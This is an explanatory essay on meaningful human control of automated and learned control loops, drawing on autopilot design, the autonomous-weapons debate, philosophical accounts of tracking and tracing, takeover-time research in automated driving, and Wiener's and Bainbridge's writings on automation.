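# Meaningful human control of automated and learned control loops

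## What is a control loop, and when is human control of it meaningful?

A control loop is a cycle that measures a system, compares the measurement with a goal and corrects the difference. A thermostat does this for a house's temperature, cruise control does it for a car's speed, and an autopilot runs several such loops at once on an aircraft. People used to make these corrections by hand, as when a helmsman watches the compass and turns the wheel. When a device takes over the correcting, a person usually stays on as supervisor, with the right to step in. This arrangement gives people meaningful human control when the system's behavior responds to human reasons and someone can fairly be held responsible for it.

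The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arguments about weapons, but the worry behind it applies more widely. A person may keep the formal right to intervene in a loop but lose the ability, because the loop runs too fast, shows too little of what it is doing, or leaves the person out of practice. Aviation is a good field for studying this because pilots have shared their work with automatic controllers for generations and investigators examine the failures closely. Delegation, or handing a task to a device, can also make flying safer. A newer question is whether there is more reason to worry when a controller's behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by engineers.

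### How an autopilot holds altitude

A pilot flying a light aircraft level at 5,000 feet presses the altitude button and lets go of the yoke. According to *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the autopilot then keeps the aircraft at the air pressure where it was flying when the pilot pressed the button. Air pressure falls with height, so the autopilot uses it to measure altitude.

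A sensor measures the air pressure. The goal is the pressure that corresponds to 5,000 feet. The controller, which turns measurements into commands, uses the difference between the two to calculate how far the nose should rise or drop. An actuator, here a small motor called a servo, moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down. The aircraft climbs or sinks, the pressure changes, and the sensor measures the new value. This return of the result to the start of the cycle is called feedback, and without it the device would set the elevator once and could not correct for gusts.

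The arithmetic can be very simple. Write h* for the target altitude and h for the measured one, so that the error is e = h* − h. A textbook controller might command a change of pitch angle

θ = k₁e − k₂v

where v is the rate of climb and k₁ and k₂ are constants that the engineer chooses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that k₁ is 0.02 degrees per foot and k₂ is 0.1 degrees per foot-per-second. An aircraft that is 100 feet low and flying level gets a command of 2 degrees nose-up. Once it is climbing at 10 feet per second with 50 feet to go, the two terms cancel and the nose is already back where it belongs for level flight. Without the second term the aircraft would tend to reach 5,000 feet still climbing, overshoot, and swing back.

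AOPA's *How it works*, a short explainer from the American association of private pilots, compares the sensor, processor and servo to a pilot's eyes, brain and muscles. The comparison holds well because the loop is the same whether a person or a device closes it.

This loop contains a smaller one. The processor needs a measurement of how far the elevator has moved, or it will overcorrect. *Stability Augmentation Mode*, a US Navy training text, describes a transmitter that provides this feedback. As a control surface moves, the transmitter produces a signal opposite in sign to the error signal. This signal grows with the deflection until it cancels the error signal.

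### Loops inside loops, and the pilot's move outward

An airliner has several such loops, nested so that each outer loop sets goals for the one inside it. The innermost loop holds pitch and bank steady against gusts. Around it, a flight-path loop holds an altitude, a heading or a speed. If the pilot selects a heading of 270 degrees, the autopilot compares that with the present heading, chooses a direction of turn, and sets a bank angle, usually no more than 30 degrees, as the inner loop's goal. The outermost loop follows the route. According to the engineering association IEEE, the flight management system, a computer that stores the whole route and data on the aircraft's performance, generates targets for altitude, speed and heading, and the autopilot uses sensor feedback to meet them.

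Pilots were originally at the centre of the control loop. One of the Wright brothers wrote that many inventors had looked for automatic ways to counter gusts, but that he and his brother preferred to depend entirely on the pilot's intelligent control. In an aircraft without automation, the pilot still moves the controls continuously to cancel each disturbance. The first autopilots took over holding attitude, later ones took over altitude and heading, and today's systems can sequence the climb, cruise, descent and approach. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how the airline pilot has changed from direct operator to adjuster of parameters. The FAA tells pilots that the combination of autopilot and flight management system places them in "a managerial role", and adds that single-engine training aircraft now carry equipment once found only in very complex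 and expensive aircraft.

The layers do not always stay connected. In heading mode, the autopilot holds the selected heading indefinitely and does not follow the stored route. A pilot who is thinking about the route may therefore be supervising a loop that no longer controls the aircraft.

Engineers call the manager's job supervisory control. A person sets the goals of an automatic loop, watches how it performs and steps in when something goes wrong, while the controller makes the moment-to-moment corrections. The FAA's procedure for using an autopilot closely matches this description. The pilot specifies the track, engages the mode, checks on the display that it has engaged, confirms that the aircraft is following, and stays ready to fly by hand. A supervisor can also intervene in the wrong way. The FAA warns pilots to either leave the autopilot alone or disconnect it, and never to try to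 "help" it. Pressure on the controls during altitude hold makes the autopilot trim the aircraft against the pilot, and the FAA says that in more than a few events such interference has ended in total loss of control and a crash.

Three phrases describe a person's role in a control loop. Someone is *in the loop* if nothing happens until they act, like a pilot who flies by hand while a display shows where to point the nose. Someone is *on the loop* if the device acts by itself while they watch and can override it, like a pilot with the autopilot engaged. A person is *out of the loop* if the device acts and no human can intervene. Psychologists also say that supervisors are out of the loop when they have lost track of what the automation is doing, so a person assigned to watch a device and override it can still be out of the loop in this second sense. Pilots can also be unsure whether they are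 in the loop or on it. According to the FAA, a common error is for pilots to become unsure whether the autopilot is following the displayed guidance or leaving that to them.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

A person can be in the right place in a control loop and still lack meaningful control. The debate on autonomous weapons began from that point. In April 2013 the British campaigning organisation Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, a critique of its government's policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

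Article 36 welcomed the ministers' promise, which it read as implicitly ruling out fully autonomous weapons. But it argued that the doctrine note cast doubt on the promise, and that the government still had to spell out what human control meant. A human would set some mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, and Article 36 did not consider that enough. It called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Two years later, in a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

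The phrase then spread without a shared understanding of what it meant. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pointed out that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left open whether the control was over the weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack. The same difficulty arises with aircraft. Nobody wants a pilot to approve every small movement of the elevator, but most people would think a pilot who only chose the destination had too little control.

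In *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), Richard Moyes of Article 36 presented a fuller version to a meeting of experts in Geneva. The paper drew on work with the researcher Heather Roff. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) lists Roff and Moyes's conditions, which include predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention. The 2013 list did not include time as a separate requirement. Governments have still not agreed on a definition, and Liu and Xu report that none is universally accepted.

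### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, thought the problem was the lack of a theory of meaningful human control, without which designers could not know what to build. The theory they proposed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) has become the standard philosophical account. Liu and Xu at one point even credit them with introducing the concept, although Liu and Xu's own history of the term starts with Article 36.

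The account borrows from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger, but still be unable to go. We excuse that inaction because the mechanism behind it does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of a mechanism to include machines, interfaces and several people at once. They arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

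Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system passes if it would have behaved differently, in the right way, had the facts or the reasons been different. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It fails the test because it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

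Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understands it. The same person must be in a position to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and to recognize that others may rightly hold him or her to account for those effects.

Judged alone, an autopilot holding altitude tracks one narrow reason and does not respond to others. When air traffic control assigns 5,000 feet to keep the aircraft clear of others, the autopilot serves that reason well. If the controller then assigns 6,000 feet, the pilot can dial it in and the aircraft will climb. But nothing in the loop measures terrain, so the autopilot will hold the same altitude even if a ridge is in the way. The FAA gives a similar case for the mode that holds a rate of climb. If the pilot commands a steeper climb than the engine can sustain, the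 autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, the point at which the wing no longer produces enough lift.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the pilot and autopilot as one system, which responds to the ridge as long as the pilot sees it and acts. Most of the tracking in a simple cockpit therefore comes from the pilot. Anything that weakens the pilot's ability to notice and act weakens the tracking of the whole system, even if the autopilot has not changed. A designer can ease the burden by simplifying the surroundings. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Assigned altitudes do something similar for aircraft.

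Tracing looks easier to satisfy, since a pilot meets both halves of the condition if she knows the autopilot's modes and knows that she is responsible for the flight path. But it can fail even when nobody is careless. The engineer may know exactly what each mode does but regard its use as the pilot's business, while the pilot accepts full responsibility but is mistaken about the mode. Neither then meets both halves of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this split between programmers and military commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap. Such a gap can arise with ordinary technology. The FAA warns that two otherwise identical aircraft can have autopilots with very different functions.

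Tracing can also include earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but still be responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, van den Hoven argues that before taking over a cockpit, a pilot has a duty to check whether its systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. Designers in turn have a duty to give him a cockpit that he can check in this way.

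### Control with nobody at the controls

If control consists in tracking and tracing, then nobody needs to be at the controls when the system acts. The legal scholar Roorda had reached the same conclusion about weapons, arguing that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, will release an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that they are to blame if they release it elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the general principle that control in the morally important sense does not require a person to be close to the action in space or time.

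A person who knows a device's limits and confines it to a setting where those limits do no harm may have more influence over the outcome than one who sits beside it waiting to press a button. Article 36 noted that the case for the lawful use of some existing weapons, such as anti-missile guns on ships, rests on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it runs. In the literature that Calvert reviews, having a human fix the operating limits in advance is called "boxed autonomy".

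Critics such as Peter Asaro insist on a human decision close to the moment of each attack. A plan made in advance covers only the situations the planner thought of, and the facts may change after launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think Roorda expects too much of existing procedures. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, on what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon: its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law on that battlefield, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could shut it down at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. A commander may be unable to assess all of this even if a rule requires it.

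Control at a distance seems more persuasive the better someone can foresee the task. Holding an altitude in managed airspace is foreseeable enough. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong describes a harder case, in which an air taxi without a pilot on board meets a thunderstorm over a city, its communications deteriorate, and another aircraft enters the same corridor. What happens next will depend on somebody's priorities, but perhaps no person will have judged that particular situation.

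A further problem for a human operator is that tracking does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system may be under meaningful human control without always following its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently follows those of designers, programmers or legislators. So an aircraft could in principle pass both tests by carrying out its designers' considered intentions while the pilot, who is responsible under the rules, had no means of stopping it. That may be acceptable in a lift, but in a cockpit people worry about whether the pilot can stop the system.

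### Which reasons should a system track?

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has objected to the word "reasons", which philosophers use in two senses. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person acts, and it may rest on a mistake. If Alida took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, but the day stayed dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

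A pilot might set the altitude hold to 5,000 feet, believing the terrain ahead is lower, when a ridge actually rises to 5,500. The pilot's motivating reason favours level flight, but the normative reason favours a climb. A designer has to decide which reason the system should track. If it follows the pilot's intentions, it flies into the ridge under what looks like perfect human control, but if it follows the facts, it must overrule the pilot.

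Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons in question should be normative, because the account relies on a theory of responsibility that needs them. An addict acts on motivating reasons all the time, and we doubt the addict's control because the good reasons to stop have no effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's text supports both readings. Their phrase "*relevant moral* reasons" sounds normative, but they also say that a weapon knowingly used for an unlawful attack satisfies tracking, since it responds to the commander's wrong reasons, which makes sense only on the motivating reading. Engineers have tended not to distinguish the two. Calvert, for instance, writes of a system's responsiveness to human reasons and intentions as if they were the same thing.

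In the second step of his argument, Veluwenkamp notes that many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a good reason for one person is a good reason for anyone in the same circumstances. If so, the pilot and the designer do not have separate sets of normative reasons, and the fact that a system tracks good reasons does not show whose control it is under. He sees three possible responses. One can reject those moral theories, which is a major concession. One can settle for motivating reasons and lose the support of theories of responsibility. Or one can stop using tracking to identify the responsible person and use tracing instead, which he thinks is the most plausible option.

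That repair seems right, but it has a practical drawback. If tracking means responsiveness to what is actually best, a system that overrides its pilot can do well on tracking, and the pilot's standing then depends entirely on tracing. Tracing requires understanding and awareness of responsibility, which a person can have without being able to do anything in the ten seconds that mattered.

### The four means of intervention

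A narrower test fills that gap. It is whether a particular human operator could have stepped in at a particular moment, rather than whether the system is answerable to humanity in general. To step in, the operator needs four things, which the table lists using the FAA's example of an autopilot that is holding too steep a climb while the airspeed falls.

| Means of intervention | What the human operator must have | In the steep climb |
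|---|---|---|
| Authority | The right to command the system, and a system that obeys | The disconnect switch works and the elevator then follows the yoke |
| Time | Long enough to notice, decide and act before harm becomes unavoidable | The pilot needs fewer seconds than remain before the stall |
| Information | Knowledge of what the system is doing, what goal it has and what it will do next | The pilot sees the airspeed falling and knows which mode is active |
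| Skill | The present ability to do the task without the device | The pilot can lower the nose and fly on by hand |

Yi's article for the World Economic Forum gives nearly the same list: the designated person needs information, competence, time and the technical means to influence the outcome. The four affect one another. A practised pilot needs less time, and an early warning gives the pilot more. But having more of one cannot make up for lacking another entirely, so even a superb pilot cannot influence the outcome with no time to act.

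The published work closest to this test is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they name four things a person needs to achieve it: causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). They add that somebody with the first three is morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

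Authority corresponds to causal power, where Sterz and colleagues usefully distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Information corresponds to epistemic access. Time and skill are not conditions in their scheme. They treat time pressure as damaging the other conditions. A few seconds' warning may be too short for the overseer to understand the problem, and if an override is available for only a split second, the overseer loses causal power as well. They deliberately leave competence out of the definition because a competent person is one who knows what to do and is able to do it, which the other conditions already cover.

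Their reasoning is sound as philosophy, but for control loops it is still useful to count time and skill separately, because a designer can remove one without changing anything else. A faster loop gives the pilot less time but doesn't change what the pilot knows. Years of reliable automation may weaken a pilot's manual skills even though the instruments stay as clear as ever. Both are also measurable, time with a stopwatch and skill in a simulator.

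The four means, in turn, do not include self-control or good intentions. Good intentions are seldom lacking in pilots on board an aircraft, who want to keep it flying. Self-control is harder to leave out, because Sterz and colleagues take it to include the capacity to keep paying attention, which a job can make impossible if it is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander. Here, attention belongs with information, because a reading on a display that nobody can keep watching has not reached the human operator. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on their conditions, treats attention as a matter of job design and recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy for overseers.

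Some experimental evidence suggests that people can sense when they lack the means of control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants did an oversight task that ended with a drone crash. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results measure how participants felt, not what they could have done.

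Engineers need something they can apply during design, and Calvert has made the most systematic recent attempt to provide it. He extracts nine principles from work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and turns them into a map of everyone who can influence an autonomous system. Users and remote supervisors are near the centre and have "proximal" control, while designers, trainers, regulators and society at large are further out and have "distal" control. The engineer asks what influence each of them has, whether they know enough to use it, and how they could learn or update the system after experience. One of the nine principles, redundancy, is an addition to the theory, which Calvert notes had no place for backup safeguards. Earlier work that he describes produced a numerical score for tracing in automated cars.

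The map helps identify people whom a cockpit-centred view leaves out, and it handles tracing well. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because someone must define and validate the relevant human reasons separately for each system. He also leaves the details of joint control between user and machine, such as how many seconds a pilot has, to each application. The four means are meant to address those details directly.

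A person can lose control by degrees. Erosion of human control is the loss of one or more of the four means while the person remains formally responsible. If an airline or a regulator openly gives a decision to a machine and relieves the pilot of responsibility for it, that is a transfer rather than erosion, and people can argue about its merits. A bad choice by a pilot who has all four means is not erosion either.

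Erosion of human control can be partial, and it can come and go within one flight. A pilot may be able to take over during cruise, when there are minutes to spare, but lack the time to do so close to the ground. This erosion need not make flying more dangerous. A controller that flies better than the pilot it displaced can reduce accidents while weakening the pilot's skill, so evidence of safer flight does not settle whether pilots can still take over.

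## Is there time to intervene in a fast loop?

Time is the easiest of the four means of intervention to measure, and people worried about it early. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people can lose effective control of a machine simply by being slow. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Factories were automating quickly at the time. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years.

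### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener argued that although people might eventually understand any machine they build, the machine may finish its task long before they do, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". His everyday example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can react to what he sees and stop. He was responding to the claim that a person can always interfere with a machine because nothing can come out of it unless somebody put it in.

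Wiener's argument was about feedback as well as speed, because people have to know what is happening before they can correct it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. In the same way, someone with a working off switch may learn too late when to use it, because the machine is fast. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

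Wiener used IBM's checkers machines as evidence, since after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the person who had programmed them. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he writes that a machine has no will and that, barring an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

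Samuel held his position for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) still complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for "man's failings". He added that Wiener himself had thought in 1952 that the only dangers of machines were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", a conclusion Samuel considered still valid.

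For the most part, Samuel was explaining where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener was asking whether anyone can correct the machine in time. An autopilot that holds 5,000 feet towards a ridge is doing what people told it to do, but the aircraft will still hit the ridge if the pilot notices it too late. Wiener's conclusion would therefore stand even if Samuel were entirely right about programmed controllers.

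Samuel's argument helps with responsibility. If a loop's purposes come from people, its actions might lead back to somebody, which is part of what tracing requires. But his exception for malfunctions is large, since a pilot most needs to step in during a malfunction. His claim that "nothing comes out" is also less obviously true of a controller that learned its behaviour. Wiener's point about time, though, applies even to a system that has learned nothing, such as the car heading for the wall.

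Not all of Wiener's examples involve a lack of time. In one, a bottle factory set to maximise production bankrupts its owner, who discovers that he should have stopped it six months earlier. He had plenty of time to intervene, but he needed somebody to count the unsold bottles. Wiener often did not distinguish this lack of information from a lack of time, though they are different failures.

### The time budget

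For a takeover to work, everything that the pilot and the aircraft have to do must fit into the time before recovery becomes impossible:

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(respond) < t(available)

The pilot first notices that something is wrong, then works out what it is, chooses a response and moves the controls. The last term on the left is the time the aircraft takes to begin responding. The available time ends at the point of no return, when the aircraft is still flying but the pilot can no longer prevent the crash.

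An invented example shows how quickly the time to intervene runs out. An aircraft is flying level when a faulty loop starts accelerating it downward at 3 m/s², about a third of the acceleration of gravity. After t seconds the pilot takes over and accelerates it upward at 5 m/s² until it stops descending.

During the fault the aircraft loses ½ × 3 × t² = 1.5t² metres and reaches a downward speed of 3t. Stopping that descent takes another (3t)² / (2 × 5) = 0.9t² metres. The total loss is

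h = 1.5t² + 0.9t² = 2.4t²

The aircraft loses a total of 38 metres if the pilot starts recovering after 4 seconds, 240 metres after 10 and 960 metres after 20. If it has 300 metres to spare, the pilot must start within about 11 seconds. At that moment the aircraft is still about 112 metres above the ground, but it is sinking at 34 metres per second and needs all of that height to level out. With no takeover it would hit the ground about 14 seconds after the fault began, so a takeover in the last three seconds would be too late to prevent the crash.

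The loss grows with the square of the delay, so waiting one more second adds about 22 metres after a 4-second delay and 50 metres after a 10-second delay. The table shows how the deadline moves when other parts of the example change.

| Version of the example | Height lost (metres) | Latest start with 300 metres to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4t² | 11.2 s |
| Fault twice as strong, 6 m/s² | 6.6t² | 6.7 s |
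| Recovery twice as strong, 10 m/s² | 1.95t² | 12.4 s |
| Fault limited to 1 m/s² | 0.6t² | 22.4 s |

Doubling the strength of the recovery gives the pilot little more than an extra second, because the aircraft loses most of the height before the recovery starts. Limiting what the faulty loop can command helps much more.

The model leaves out a lot, including variations in acceleration and the moment an aircraft takes to respond, which comes out of the pilot's 11 seconds. The calculation still shows that anyone who certifies an aircraft must assume a figure for how much of the available time the pilot will need, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX.

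### How quickly drivers take over

The largest body of measurements comes from studies of automated driving. In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator, often reading or watching a video, while the automation drives. A warning sounds, or a hazard appears, and the experimenters time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, which gave 520 average take-over times from 4,556 participants. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of the spread reflects differences in the task. Participants who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and evidently felt no urgency.

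Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what makes people slower to take over. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. A longer time budget added 1.35 seconds, which they attributed to motivation as well as ability, since drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The second takeover in an experiment was about a second faster than the first. They found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

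It would be a mistake to use the 2.72-second average as a safety allowance. It leaves out participants who never responded, and those are the people a designer should worry about most. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accidents depend on the slowest responses and that their analysis cannot show how long a safe time budget would be. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and participants knew they were in an experiment. Many had also practised, since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions.

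Real cars have produced shorter times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, describes an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with a calculated average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. The most likely explanation is that drivers testing a car keep their eyes on the road. If so, we can infer little from this average about how quickly a driver watching a film would take over.

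### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found drivers reacting quickly but dangerously, braking or steering sharply, when they had little time or a heavy mental load. Their analysis measured when drivers acted but not how well.

Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the time until the driver's first *conscious* input, and equate conscious control of the vehicle with meaningful human control. They do not use the moment when the driver is physically ready to steer, because it changes little between situations and may be largely a reflex. But the usual sign of a conscious input is a steering wheel turned by more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10 per cent, and a startled driver who swerves blindly would pass that test. For control to be meaningful, the driver must at least know what the swerve is meant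 to avoid.

Experimenters recommend giving drivers more time than they take, on average, to first act. In one 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers travelling at 60 km/h had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over. Their average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, so giving them more than 7 seconds hardly changed when they first acted. The experimenters still recommended 15 seconds. Across the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, while the average takeover times are mostly between 2 and 3.5 seconds.

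Only part of that difference is time for understanding, because the driver also needs time to complete the manoeuvre, and some researchers were aiming for comfort as well as safety. The most common time budget in the field, 7 seconds, covers about 230 metres of road at 120 km/h. The 2013 study behind it found that drivers given 7 seconds still had low awareness of their situation.

Liang and colleagues call the time left after the driver's first conscious input the *takeover buffer*. If a driver has 7 seconds and acts after 3, the buffer is 4 seconds, and the car has to respond within that time. A negative buffer means the driver never had enough time. The researchers would like the automation to adjust its warning to the driver and the road, giving more notice to someone badly distracted. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

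Adjustable warnings work when the automation can detect a problem in advance. A car can announce the end of a motorway a minute ahead, and better sensors can detect a stopped lorry sooner. A fault inside the control loop comes without that warning. In the invented example, the pilot's available time starts when the aircraft begins to drop, whether or not a warning sounds. The aircraft would lose only 18 metres of height if the pilot took over after 2.72 seconds, but 540 metres, far beyond the margin, if the pilot needed 15 seconds to work out what was wrong.

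### Pilots who are expecting trouble, and pilots who are not

Airline pilots train for emergencies far more than drivers do, but simulator experiments suggest that how well they respond still depends on whether they expect the emergency. Eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies that matched ones they had practised in training. They responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies arrived in the familiar way, but less appropriately and with wide variation between pilots when the same emergencies came as a surprise.

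This is probably because the pilots had rehearsed the response more than the recognition. Regulations require standardised checks, which are therefore fairly predictable, and a pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail has little to diagnose. Such training shortens the time needed to decide and act but may leave noticing and diagnosing almost as slow as before.

Training can be made less predictable. In another simulator experiment, pilots who had trained on unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected situation than those trained on predictable ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, so a routine check could fail to show which pilots would cope better in an emergency.

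The pace of the training may matter too. *Negative transfer of training*, a simulator study published by the FAA, compared two ways, labelled "Freeze" and "Dynamic", of teaching pilots to recover from a stall. Pilots in the Freeze group tended to push the nose down more aggressively in a surprise stall, while those in the Dynamic group seemed better at telling a stall from something else. These were trends rather than firm results, but the study still warned against too sharp a contrast between simulator stalls that pilots can handle at their own pace and real stalls that they cannot.

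These experiments mainly show how well pilots responded, so they don't establish how many seconds diagnosis takes. They do suggest that a diagnosis time measured on pilots who know what is coming will be too short for pilots who don't. Training is not a permanent solution either, because pilots who rarely fly by hand can lose the skill.

### Slack, and limits set in advance

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system *tightly coupled* if its steps follow quickly in a fixed order and nobody can easily pause it. Designers must build in any spare time or backup, because people have no time to improvise it once trouble starts. A loosely coupled system has slack. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, can stop for a week without harm.

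Perrow thought the worst systems combined tight coupling with complex interactions, in which parts affect one another in ways that people don't expect or can't easily see. Complex interactions make faults slower to diagnose, while tight coupling leaves less time to diagnose them. Making faults easier to recognise or giving the system more slack can reduce the danger.

Height gives an aircraft slack, so the coupling tightens as the aircraft descends to land. An astronaut in orbit may have more slack. Hong recounts how John Glenn insisted on taking manual control when his spacecraft's automatic system began to malfunction. Pointing the wrong way does not make a spacecraft fall out of orbit, so a fault of that kind leaves time for a person to notice and correct it.

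When a loop has no slack and none can be added, people can still control it by setting limits in advance. An engineer can spend months deciding how much the loop may command, testing the decision and asking others to check it, before the machine applies it at its own speed. Wiener's advice to get the purpose right is therefore useful even when people can't intervene in time. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft uses the same idea, pulling the aircraft up if the pilot has not acted near the last possible moment.

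Limits set before flight can also give the pilot enough time to intervene. Restricting the faulty loop in the example to 1 m/s² doubles the deadline from 11.2 to 22.4 seconds. Alternatively, the engineer could make the loop disconnect after 4 seconds. If the aircraft then kept sinking at a constant 12 metres per second, the pilot would have nearly 26 seconds from the start of the fault.

But a loop limited to commanding 1 m/s² may be too weak to hold the aircraft steady in a violent gust or pull it away from a real danger. When they set such a limit, engineers have to weigh the harm a faulty loop could do against the good a working one could do with the same authority, and they may weigh it wrongly.

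They may also choose the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to run a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Nobody can correct this mistake during the few minutes of an actual attack. With aircraft there is usually a later chance, because engineers can study an incident and change the limits for later flights. This is also a control loop, closed by people, but it takes weeks or years. Wiener saw that two controllers work badly together when their time scales are very different, whichever is slower. Until the engineers finish, every aircraft of the type flies with the old limits.

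## What does supervising automation do to attention and skill?

Extra seconds help a pilot only if the pilot is paying attention when they begin and can still do the controller's job. Supervising automation tends to weaken both attention and skill. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, and that more may depend on the operator as the control system becomes more advanced.

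### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable and inefficient will try to get them out of the loop by automating everything possible. The human operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit human abilities, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

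The tasks left to people are usually watching the controller and taking over if it goes wrong. Bainbridge discussed takeover first, citing studies of plant operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with the minimum number of actions, while beginners made the process swing back and forth around the target. Much of the difference is in gain and timing, meaning how strongly to correct an error and when, which the constants k₁ and k₂ roughly determine in the altitude controller described earlier. A person needs practice to maintain these refinements, and Bainbridge thought they suffer most when a physical skill goes unused.

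A former expert who has spent years only monitoring an automated process may make it oscillate as soon as he takes over. He then has trouble telling whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the oscillation, and adjusting his earlier corrections adds to his workload. Something is probably already wrong with the process when he has to step in, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, even though his skills have likely declined and he has more to do.

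Diagnosis depends on knowledge, and people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Some of an operator's knowledge lasts only for a shift. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once from an automatic controller has no time to do this and must act on very little information. The drivers who grabbed the wheel within three seconds were in a similar position.

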